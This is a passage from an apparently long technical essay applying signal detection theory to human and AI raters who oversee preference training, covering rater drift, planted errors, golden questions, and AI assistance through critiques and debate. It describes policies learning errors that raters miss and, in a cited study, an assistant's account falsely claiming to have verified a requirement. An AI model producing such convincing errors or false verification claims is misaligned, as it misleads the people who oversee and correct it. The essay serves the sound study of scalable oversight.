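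A researcher can easily add or remove lists and bold text without changing the content of an answer, but extra length usually adds information or repetition. Confidence is even harder to vary, because "this drug causes headaches" and "this drug may cause headaches" are different claims, and the evidence may support only the second. To test agreement, the researcher can keep the answer the same and change the question, so that the user states a belief that the answer supports in only one version. Any difference in approval then comes from what the rater thinks the user wants to hear.

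## Experiments that would measure drift

When a developer compares verdicts from the first and tenth months of a project, the outputs have changed and the raters may have changed too. An experiment can separate the two effects by having raters from both stages judge outputs from both stages.

### The crossed design

Raters in the first month can't judge outputs that the policy won't write until the tenth. A laboratory can get around this by holding some raters in reserve:

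1. Before training, recruit 60 raters, give them all the same instructions and practice, and have them judge the same 100 outputs as a baseline.
2. Randomly assign 30 of them to ordinary rating work. Pay the other 30 to stay available without seeing any of the project's outputs.
3. Save outputs from the first and last checkpoints (stored versions of the policy), using the same prompts for both. Obtain gold labels from specialists, or by running the code.
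4. In a single week, have all the raters judge outputs from both checkpoints in random order, with no sign of which checkpoint wrote them.
5. Calculate H, F, d′ and c for each of the four combinations.

The reserve raters stand in for early raters. Some working raters will quit during the project, and those who stay may be more careful than those who leave, or just more tolerant of dull work. The baseline scores can show whether those two groups differed at the start.

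The numbers in this table are invented.

| | First checkpoint's outputs | Last checkpoint's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve raters | H 80%, F 30%, d′ 1.37, c −0.16 | H 80%, F 49%, d′ 0.87, c −0.41 |
| Working raters | H 87%, F 41%, d′ 1.37, c −0.46 | H 87%, F 61%, d′ 0.87, c −0.71 |

Across each row, where the same raters judge different outputs, sensitivity falls by 0.50 and c by 0.25, as happens when incorrect outputs become more convincing by half a standard deviation. Down each column, different raters judge the same outputs. Sensitivity doesn't change and c falls by 0.30, so months of rating work have made people more lenient. A simple before-and-after comparison, which uses only the top left and bottom right cells, would show c falling by 0.55 but would not show how much of that fall came from the policy and how much from the raters.

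The two effects might interact. If the working raters had learned the policy's habits, their d′ for the last checkpoint might be 1.20 instead of 0.87. A before-and-after comparison would then show a drop of only 0.17, so the developer would underestimate how hard the errors had become to detect for anyone new to the policy, including its users.

A recent result shows why the missing cells matter. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, had people compare a human answer with an AI answer and identify either the AI one or the human one. When people looked for the AI answer, d′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5, and when they looked for the human answer, it was 1.10 and 0.27. The texts had certainly changed, since people had relied heavily on length to spot GPT-4, and GPT-5's answers were much closer to human ones in length. But each model had its own series of studies,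 and nobody in the GPT-5 series judged GPT-4's answers, so a difference between the two groups of judges could explain part of the fall in d′.

### Choosing outputs and checking the gold labels

As a policy improves, its remaining errors tend to be on harder questions, and raters may miss them for that reason alone. The laboratory should therefore separately analyse the prompts that both checkpoints got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. It could also have raters judge outputs from a policy trained on gold labels to about the same accuracy. If raters miss that policy's errors just as often, training on approval is probably not the cause.

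Mistakes in the gold labels can look like drift. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong for both correct and incorrect outputs. Rater A's d′ would then appear to be 1.21 instead of 1.37. If the specialists also missed errors in the last checkpoint's outputs, and 15% of the labels were wrong, d′ would appear to be 0.92 with no change in the rater. Automatic marking can be much worse. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) studied language models answering factual questions and had people check the marking program. They found a missed-match rate of 30.1%, where a missed match is a correct answer that the program scored as wrong.

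All four cells need the same mix of correct and incorrect outputs, because raters adjust their criterion to the mix. An even mix gives the most precise estimates, but raters who are used to a policy that is right 90% of the time may notice the extra errors and become stricter. To measure the criterion, c, under normal conditions, the laboratory can mix a few test outputs into the raters' ordinary work.

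### Anchor items

The crossed design can't detect a change that affects both groups of raters, such as ten months of using better chatbots at home. Anchor items can detect it because their outputs and gold labels never change. Developers have to plan for these items because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, people labelling the widely used preference datasets rarely rate the same output twice.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built an alarm on this principle for AI judges, whose behaviour can change when a company updates the underlying model. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items that have human labels. The statistical test works like a series of bets that the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed, with a stake that grows when the bets succeed. With one quality score and a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 40 times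 its starting value. The limit holds however often anyone checks the result. An ordinary significance test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. A developer who runs an ordinary test on the fixed set every week has the same problem, though the false alarm rate would be lower with fewer tests.

Li's method detected a change of model version in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation. Human raters are harder to monitor because they may remember the anchors. With a pool of 300 anchors, each rater could judge 30 new ones every month for ten months without repeats. The early policy's style may also start to look dated, so the laboratory should add newer anchors while keeping some of the old ones.

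Small sets of repeated items can easily miss a change in how a rater labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without knowing it. For one set of papers, the share that one annotator called "annoying" rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Among that annotator's repeated items, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way. Two changes are far too few to confirm a shift, because an exact test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level.

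Raters also have to repeat their ratings under the same conditions. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator re-rated some images after six months and seemed to have become more critical of errors in how the images represented a community. But the second round was shorter, which may have let the annotator look more carefully.

### Planted errors of graded subtlety

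A researcher can control how hard errors are to find by planting them in correct outputs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses this method to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Each paper has a clean copy and three flawed ones. Each flawed copy contains four errors: one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one in a citation. Each type is subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Reviews of the clean copy show how often the system reports errors that aren't there.

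With human raters, the researcher shows each person only one version of an output and records how often people reject each level of error. A curve called the psychometric function then summarizes the results:

P(reject) = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − ℓ) × Φ((x − m)/w)

Here x is how obvious the error is, and r₀ is the share of clean outputs that the rater rejects. The curve is halfway up at m, and w describes how gradually it rises. The lapse rate ℓ is the share of outputs on which the rater would miss even the most obvious error, usually through inattention.

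Leaving the lapse rate ℓ out of the model can make an inattentive rater look insensitive. A rater who catches 99.9% of blatant errors when paying attention, but lapses 5% of the time, catches only about 95% overall. That lowers the z value of the detection rate from 3.1 to 1.6, so a curve fitted without a lapse term comes out flatter. Estimating ℓ requires showing the rater many blatant errors. With only 40, a rater who lapses 5% of the time has a 13% chance of missing none.

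The midpoint m doesn't measure sensitivity by itself, because a lenient rater also needs a more obvious error before rejecting an output. The clean copies solve this. At each level of error,

d′(x) = z(approval rate for clean outputs) − z(approval rate at level x)

| | Clean | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in month 1 | 80% | 68% | 45% | 12% |
| Approved in month 10 | 91% | 83% | 65% | 25% |
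| d′ in both months, approximately | | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

This hypothetical rater approves twice as many blatant errors in month 10 as before, but still distinguishes flawed from clean outputs equally well. Only the rater's threshold for approval has shifted, by half a standard deviation.

Planted errors are much less informative without a false alarm rate. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts a study in which researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of only 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors. We can't tell from that average whether they overlooked the rest or noticed some and didn't think them worth reporting.

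The method works best with a physical scale, such as the brightness of a light, and text has none. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a "subtle" mathematical error may be easier to find than a "subtle" citation error. Judges may also ignore distinctions that the researcher has built in. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether using a tool would improve a situation and scored the benefit from −3 to +3. In most of the models whose criterion they could estimate well, approval jumped at one point on the scale and was flat on either side. These models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed but not to how much. The slope of a smooth curve fitted to such data doesn't correspond to any gradual change in judgment. A separate panel of people should therefore grade the planted errors before the experiment begins.

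### Adaptive staircases

An adaptive staircase adjusts the difficulty as the rater works. The rater sees one output with a planted error and one without, and picks the flawed one. The next error is subtler after two right answers in a row and more obvious after any wrong answer. The difficulty settles where the rater has an even chance of getting two in a row right. The chance of one right answer is then √0.5, or 71%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.77 in a paired comparison. A rater who has lost sensitivity will need more obvious errors to stay at this level. The outputs have to come in pairs, because with single outputs a rater who became more lenient would also need more obvious errors.

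A staircase is easy to run in a vision laboratory, where a computer can make a pattern slightly fainter and show it again within a second. For text, it needs a large stock of errors already graded by difficulty, and the rater has to read something new on each trial. At five minutes a pair, 40 trials take more than three hours, so a few fixed levels of difficulty are probably more practical for long outputs.

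### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Raters could stay just as good at catching planted errors while becoming much worse at catching the policy's own, because researchers plant errors they can think of and optimization favours errors that raters miss. Similarly, the probe that Wen and colleagues tested on code did well only on planted errors.

Planted errors in database queries can differ in kind from natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studies a system that answers questions by querying databases. The system checks for faults that are easy to plant, such as a missing table or a number that appears in no result. Venkat and Anjali worry more about valid queries that answer the wrong question. In their example, a query with no visible fault counts the sites in a state by reading the location column. It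 returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. A confidence score that combined the checks with agreement between repeated answers had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.62 on 1,534 benchmark questions.

One way to test whether planted errors are realistic is to see if people can tell them from genuine ones. In *CORRECT* (2025), four experts looked at records of failures in teams of AI agents. They judged 42.3% of the genuine failures and 47.1% of the synthetic ones to be genuine. This gives a d′ of about −0.1, so the experts could hardly tell the two kinds apart.

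Synthetic errors can convince people and still leave out whole classes of real error, which may be the ones that raters miss. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 83.7% of the synthetic student programs for human work and even rated them as more plausible than real ones. But the synthetic errors were less varied. Of the real programs, 28.3% had errors that fit none of the named types.

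When errors are simple enough to match exactly, a researcher can measure coverage, the share of a model's real errors that appear among synthetic ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 of a model's own multiplication mistakes and generated 10,000 synthetic errors for each. Nearly all of the real mistakes appeared among the synthetic ones, yet training on synthetic errors failed to teach models to correct themselves. No comparable check exists for misleading paragraphs, which can go wrong in too many ways to match exactly.

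A safer method starts with the policy's real errors. Specialists correct faulty outputs from the last checkpoint, changing as little as possible, and raters then judge either the original or the corrected version. The test therefore uses errors that optimization produced, although a correction may disturb the style or leave another error. Planted errors are still useful for checking whether raters have changed, because the same ones can be reused throughout the project.

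### Confidence ratings and ROC curves

Confidence ratings supply the extra thresholds needed to trace a rater's ROC curve. Suppose a rater judges 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs on a four-level scale.

| | Surely good | Probably good | Probably bad | Surely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 46 | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Incorrect outputs | 10 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The researcher adds up the counts from the left. Counting only "surely good" as approval gives an H of 46% and an F of 10%. Adding "probably good" gives 80% and 30%, and adding "probably bad" as well gives 95% and 55%. Plotted as z(H) against z(F), the three points lie close to a line with a slope of 1.24. The sensitivity index for unequal variances, d_a, is 1.32.

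The ordinary d′ at these three points is 1.18, 1.37 and 1.52. A rater who only became more lenient would therefore appear more sensitive to a researcher who relied on a single yes-or-no threshold. As in the reweighting model, a slope above 1 is also a sign that further training may reduce sensitivity.

Confidence ratings also have weaknesses. Kornbrot (2005) observes in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* that sensitivity estimated from ratings usually depends somewhat on the confidence level. If people use the extreme ratings less consistently than the middle ones, the points no longer fall on a straight line. Raters may also avoid "surely bad" out of politeness, or claim to be sure because confident answers pay better, as in the programming task by Wen and colleagues. The payment rule should therefore make honest confidence ratings earn the most on average.

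### One regression for all the verdicts

Pooling everyone's verdicts ignores differences between raters and between outputs. A mixed-effects probit regression handles both. Let k be +½ for a correct output and −½ for an incorrect one. The detection model then becomes

P(approve) = Φ(d′ × k − c)

so the regression estimates d′ and c directly. Each of them can depend on the checkpoint and the group of raters. With L = 1 for the last checkpoint, W = 1 for working raters, and 0 otherwise, the invented results of the crossed design are

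d′ = 1.37 − 0.50L  and  c = −0.16 − 0.25L − 0.30W

An L × W term in each equation shows whether working raters respond differently to the last checkpoint. The researcher also includes random effects, which let each rater have their own d′ and c and let each output look somewhat better or worse than others of its kind. These effects stop the analysis from treating ten verdicts on one unusually persuasive error as ten independent pieces of evidence.

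The random effects also change the scale of the estimates. If outputs differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 and raters' thresholds with one of 0.4, the regression's coefficients are √(1 + 0.64 + 0.16), or 1.34, times those calculated from pooled rates. A pooled d′ of 1.37 becomes 1.84, so researchers shouldn't compare d′ from this regression with d′ from a simple table of pooled rates. The basic version also assumes that correct and incorrect outputs vary equally. If optimization has produced a few extremely convincing errors among many ordinary ones, the model needs a separate variance for each kind of output and checkpoint.

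### Response times

Evidence-accumulation models use the time a decision takes as well as its result. In the best-known version, the diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for approval and one for rejection. The average rate v reflects how clear the evidence is. The distance B between the boundaries reflects caution, and a starting point closer to one boundary reflects a leaning toward that answer. With a neutral starting point and noise of standard size,

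accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−Bv))  and  mean decision time = (B/2v) × tanh(Bv/2)

With v at 1 and B at 1.5, accuracy is 82%. If the rater becomes hasty and B falls to 1, accuracy drops to 73% and decisions take half as long. If the evidence becomes less clear and v falls to 0.67, accuracy also drops to 73%, but decisions take 9% longer. Verdicts alone couldn't distinguish these cases. More pay per item might make a hasty rater slow down, but wouldn't make the evidence clearer.

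Researchers developed these models mainly for decisions that take a second or two. Judging an answer can take minutes, most of it spent reading, and a single glaring error may decide the rating at once. Longer outputs take longer to judge whatever the rater thinks of them, and some raters take breaks. A time limit can also remove the information, as it did in the reading task by Wen and colleagues.

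Careful reading and indecision can take equally long. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while choosing between two responses. Those who agreed with others were more likely to have reread text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses at least twice. A laboratory could record which parts a rater reads and use total time only as a rough check, such as for flagging verdicts given faster than anyone could read the output.

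### How many outputs and raters

The sampling variance of z(p) is about p(1 − p) / (n × φ²), where n is the number of verdicts and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(p). At a hit rate of 0.8 this is 2.04/n, and at a false approval rate of 0.3 it is 1.74/n. The variance of d′ is their sum, 3.78/n. Comparing two checkpoints doubles it to 7.56/n. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.5 at the usual 5% level,

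n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7.56 / 0.5² ≈ 237

To detect a fall of 0.5 in d′, the laboratory needs about 240 correct and 240 incorrect outputs per checkpoint if every verdict is independent. The same sample can detect a shift of 0.25 in c, because the standard error of c is half that of d′. Detecting a fall of 0.25 in d′ takes four times as many outputs, about 950 of each kind. Testing whether working raters' response to the last checkpoint differs by 0.5 in d′ takes about 475 of each kind in each of the four cells.

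Verdicts on the same output are usually correlated. If five raters judge each output and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the experiment needs 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, times as many verdicts as it would if they were independent. That is about 530 verdicts each on correct and incorrect outputs, but only 106 different outputs of each kind. Using fewer outputs can be worthwhile because gold labels are expensive. If the last checkpoint is right 90% of the time, finding 106 errors means checking about 1,060 outputs.

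If 60 raters each judge 80 outputs, 20 correct and 20 incorrect from each of the two checkpoints, every cell has 600 verdicts on correct outputs and 600 on incorrect ones. At five minutes per output, each rater would work for less than seven hours.

When the laboratory compares working raters with reserve raters, collecting more judgments from each person can't make up for having too few raters. If raters' criteria have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a difference of 0.3 in c takes about 28 people in each group, even if everyone judges an unlimited number of outputs. Adjusting for each person's criterion on the baseline test reduces this to about ten per group if that criterion has a correlation of 0.8 with their criterion at the end. The comparison between checkpoints depends less on the number of raters because each person judges both, so a person's consistent leniency affects both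 results.

### Testing the detection model

The analysis assumes that d′ and c can change separately. A laboratory can test this on its own raters by keeping the outputs fixed and changing only the raters' reasons to approve. For example, it can tell raters that 50% of the outputs are correct in one session and 80% in another, or move part of the bonus from correct approvals to correct rejections. If the assumption holds, c should move in the direction given by the formula for the best criterion, and d′ should stay the same.

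Kornbrot reports that sensitivity passed this test in very many experiments on perception and memory that ran each condition separately. People generally moved their criterion in the right direction, but by less than they should have according to the formula.

Language models can pass a similar test, roughly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six models, each before and after post-training, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The prompt said that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so the criterion couldn't move. In the other 48, the higher figure always moved it toward answering "AI". The fairest test was the 14 comparisons in which no condition produced such one-sided answers. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while d′ shifted reliably in only three, with an average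 change of 0.10. A laboratory that found a similar side effect in its raters could still interpret a fall of 0.5 in d′, but not one of 0.1.

Cacioli's experiment shows how the test can fail. Three language models answered factual questions at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The average log-probability a model assigned to its own answer served as the evidence. Cacioli predicted that temperature would shift the criterion and leave sensitivity alone, but both changed. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15, while the criterion, c, moved from about −2.9 to −1.4. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, and the accuracy of one fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature had changed the answers, so the items were no longer fixed. Training a policy changes the items in the same way, so the test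 has to use stored outputs.

Cacioli also tried instructions to be more cautious, which barely moved the criterion and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Human raters might instead become more sensitive. If a bonus for catching errors makes them read more carefully, d′ will rise along with c, and this real improvement would confound the test. Fixing the reading time and keeping total expected pay the same should reduce the problem.

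To pass the test, a laboratory has to show that any change in d′ is small, and a non-significant result from a small sample doesn't show that. Ruling out changes larger than 0.25 in either direction takes about 1,040 independent verdicts of each kind per condition, assuming the true change is zero.

A shift in c may also come from a preference for one of the answer buttons. Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing some questions, so that "no" meant using the tool. In four of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance to use the tool was a preference for answering "no". Human raters could likewise answer "Is this output acceptable?" in some sessions and "Does this output have a serious fault?" in others. A genuinely lenient rater would answer "yes" more often to the first question and "no" more often to the second.

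Raters who pass all these tests may still behave in ways that the detection model leaves out. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used an automated search to find models of how people recognise words they have seen before. On people whose data the search hadn't used, the equal-variance detection model averaged 61.8 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while the best group of discovered models averaged 52.0. A laboratory should therefore check whether adding terms to the detection model, such as the rater's previous verdict, improves its predictions, and whether doing so changes the estimated drift.

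### Hidden test questions and pay

Many companies check raters with hidden test questions, often called golden questions, whose answers the company already knows. These can also provide evidence of drift, but raters who know that test questions affect their pay have a reason to look for them.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a contract that pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for doing well on n hidden questions. If a rater's effort were fixed above the passing standard, the role of luck in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as n grew. But a rater who is almost sure to pass can save effort by working only slightly above the standard. Under the best contract that gets the desired effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to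 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary ones. They suggest picking pairs in which a reward model scores one response much higher than the other, then having experts check them. They tested such questions with 90 annotators recruited online, alongside more obvious checks containing instructions such as "Please select the first option." For each type, they compared annotators who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining questions when they were divided by the golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful annotators.

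Obvious attention checks can miss real changes in a rater's reliability. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images with ten attention checks mixed in. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, passing six of the ten checks. Another passed eight, which counted as acceptable, but their accuracy fell in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

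A reward model picks golden questions from the pairs it is most certain about, so they can show whether a rater is paying attention but not whether the rater can catch a convincing error. If the reward model has learned to favour confident mistakes, and the experts miss them too, the company will pay raters to favour them as well. A better set would include errors from the current policy that specialists have confirmed.

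A laboratory can test whether raters recognise the hidden test questions by asking them, at the end of a session, to mark the items they think were tests, then calculating d′ with the test questions as the signal. If d′ is well above zero, raters may be doing well on the test questions because they take special care with them. The laboratory should also keep the questions that decide pay separate from its anchor items, so that raters have no financial reason to treat the anchors differently from the rest of their work.

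## Whether assistance improves raters' judgment or only makes them stricter

A developer who finds that raters approve too many wrong outputs can assist them, for example with an AI model that points out possible errors. If false approvals then fall, the raters may have become better at recognising errors, or they may only have become more willing to reject outputs. Distinguishing the two requires the hit rate on correct outputs, so a study of assistance has to report it alongside the false approval rate.

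### Three ways to halve false approvals

Suppose that Rater A tries three assistants, and each one cuts the false approval rate from 30% to 15%.

| Effect of the assistant | Correct outputs approved | Incorrect outputs approved | d′ | c | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Points out real errors | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | +0.10 | 82.5% |
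| Makes the rater more suspicious of everything | 63% | 15% | 1.37 | +0.35 | 74% |
| Reverses half of the rater's approvals at random | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | +0.64 | 62.5% |

On an ROC plot, assistance that points out real errors moves Rater A straight left, onto a better curve. General suspicion moves the rater down and left along the old curve. Random reversals move the rater halfway toward the bottom left corner, onto a worse curve.

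When most outputs are good, general suspicion leads raters to reject many correct ones. If 90% of outputs were correct, the more suspicious rater would catch 15 more errors in every 1,000 outputs and wrongly reject 154 more correct ones. That might be worthwhile if errors were dangerous enough, but a developer could get the same result by telling raters to be stricter, without paying for an assistant.

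### Written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Labelers then listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeler had deliberately made hard to detect. Assisted labelers found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone.

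Identifying the right flaw more often is better evidence of improved detection than rejecting more answers, because suspicion alone doesn't tell a labeler what the flaw is. But labelers who make more complaints are also more likely to include the right one. Labelers found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries with assistance and 54% without it, and assistance lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Those summaries had no gold labels, so the lower ratings could reflect either better detection or harsher standards.

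Saunders and colleagues recognised that labelers might be accepting misleading critiques, so they asked the people who wrote the deliberately flawed summaries to judge each critique. These writers considered 71% of critiques valid when labelers had assistance and 73% when they didn't. With assistance, valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary in this check had a planted flaw, so the check can't show how often assisted labelers would reject a flawless one.

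The figures are consistent with assistance mostly making labelers stricter. Suppose that invalid critiques are equally common on flawed and flawless summaries, that critiques fall on summaries at random, and that labelers reject any summary with at least one critique. Assistance would then lower the false approval rate from 43% to 26%, but also the hit rate from 80% to 68%. Sensitivity would barely change, from 1.0 to 1.1, while c would rise from −0.32 to +0.10. Real labelers probably care how serious a fault is, and other assumptions would give a larger gain in sensitivity. Including a set of flawless summaries in the study would have settled the question.

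McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, measured false complaints as well as bugs caught. They trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, using ChatGPT-written programs to which contractors had added subtle bugs. Other contractors reviewed programs either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. CriticGPT caught more of the added bugs than contractors working alone, but it raised more trivial objections and reported more bugs that did not exist.

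The researchers could adjust the length of the critiques. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones, much as changing a detector's threshold moves it along its ROC curve. Contractors working with the critic achieved a better trade-off between real and invented bugs than the critic alone could reach at any length. They caught about as many bugs as the critic while inventing fewer, partly because they often deleted its comments.

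The comparison with unaided contractors matters more for preference training. The teams found more real problems than people alone, but they also reported more invented and trivial ones, so a change in threshold could explain some of the improvement. All the test programs contained known bugs, so rejecting one because of an invented bug would still be correct. The results therefore can't show how many good programs assisted raters would reject. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between real and invented bugs would be best for training.

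They also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Some of this gap could come from the critic picking out the worse answers, which is useful in itself, and some from contractors believing mistaken critiques. Showing contractors equally confident critiques of answers known to be correct would measure how often they believe mistaken ones.

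### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds about a story that they could read but the judges could not, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

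A judge who chooses between two answers can't be lenient toward both, so a change of criterion doesn't explain the rise in accuracy from 60% to 88%. By the formula for paired comparisons, d′ rose from 0.36 to 1.66.

Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is correct half the time and the judge can question it. Judges were right 78% of the time, but they did much worse when the consultant was wrong, which suggests that they were too ready to agree. With a neutral criterion, 78% accuracy implies a d′ of 1.54. Someone who heard two arguments and judged each that well would be right 86% of the time. The detection model therefore predicts most of debate's ten-point advantage from hearing both sides, even if neither argument became easier to judge. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same maximum length, so hearing a second side didn't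 mean that judges had more to read.

With AI judges, selecting debaters' most persuasive arguments raised accuracy, but doing the same for consultants lowered it, because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. The result for consultants resembles the loss of sensitivity expected from ordinary preference training, and debate seems to have reversed that loss. But Khan and colleagues warn that their debates depended on verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story the judge couldn't check.

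Debate may also become less effective as the supervised systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Engels and colleagues tested four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed skill gap, but every game's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have found smaller benefits. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, without any text hidden from the judges. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single consultant.

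Participants again chose between two answers, so leniency doesn't explain the result. However, about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If that group had given up its beliefs and guessed, its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points. Its final accuracy of 57.6% corresponds to a d′ of only 0.27 and, with about 90 people in the group, is only one and a half standard errors above chance.

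In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that the model they were checking was usually right. The 192 participants answered hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language after talking to a model whose answer was right three times out of four. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the overall benefit was not significant. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75% accuracy.

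People who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. They may have judged better, or they may simply have trusted the model less. If accepting the model's answer counts as approval, then

change in accuracy = ¾ × change in H − ¼ × change in F

If H stayed the same, F would have to fall by 16 points to raise overall accuracy by four points. If F fell by more than that, people must also have rejected more of the model's correct answers. The two overall accuracy figures can't show which happened.

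A trial of AI-assisted court review had more encouraging results, although participants checked legal filings, not AI outputs. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. An AI assistant recommended a verdict on each requirement and highlighted the passages that supported it. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement.

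The students became both faster and more accurate, which suggests that the evidence became clearer, since people who merely become more cautious should slow down. But most cases met most of the requirements, so students could also have become faster and more accurate by being readier to say "satisfied". The pattern across requirements supports a real benefit, because the largest gains, with up to 62% fewer errors, came where students had to search long documents. Finding the relevant passage takes much longer than checking one the assistant has highlighted.

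### AI models as overseers

Chen and colleagues' study of AI models checking restaurant recommendations reports both kinds of error, so its results can be used to test whether assistance improves judgment or only makes raters stricter. Many human studies don't allow this test. The five models gave 4,551 usable verdicts. The table converts their pooled results from the researchers' convention, in which an error is the signal, to the rater's.

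| Assistant's account of its work | Correct recommendations approved | Incorrect recommendations approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.4% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Short summary | 50% | about 1% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Detailed account | 40% | 0% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Detailed, with a special check of one requirement | 40% | 0% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

The special check was fictitious. When the recommendation was wrong, the account included a false claim to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed. The overseers still caught every error, but longer accounts made them reject more good recommendations. Chen and colleagues calculated that the detailed account would be worth including only if missing an error were about fifteen times as bad as rejecting a good recommendation.

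These results came from customer reviews that didn't name the restaurant. The missing name was a stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections. Adding it to each review eliminated that objection and, in the most susceptible model, lowered wrongful rejections from 96% to 65%. But even with names, that model rejected more good recommendations as the accounts grew longer, starting from 25%. Its confidence didn't help identify the errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 for wrongful rejections and 94.9 for correct approvals.

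The errors were easy to catch because the review that exposed each one was always on screen. A model already caught 98.6% of them, so the experiment could show almost no improvement in detection. It also doesn't show whether a persuasive account could hide an error that takes work to find, which is the kind of error that optimizing for approval favours.

Chen and colleagues tested no human overseers, and people may react differently from models. A model processes every review each time, while a person may skim or get tired. In Benk and Miller's experiment with word puzzles, AI recommendations made people more willing to accept a theme, which is the opposite of becoming stricter. Even among the five models Chen and colleagues tested, two from Anthropic hardly changed.

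### Time, expertise and fresh labels

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists open questions about systematic human error in training. It covers cases where a right answer exists, at least in theory, and the model being trained has more knowledge than its raters. The questions include whether raters should have more time, discuss their verdicts or combine them, and whether they ignore AI assistants or follow them too closely.

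Detection theory gives a standard for how closely to follow an assistant. If the rater and the assistant make independent errors, the best possible combination has

combined d′ = √(rater's d′² + assistant's d′²)

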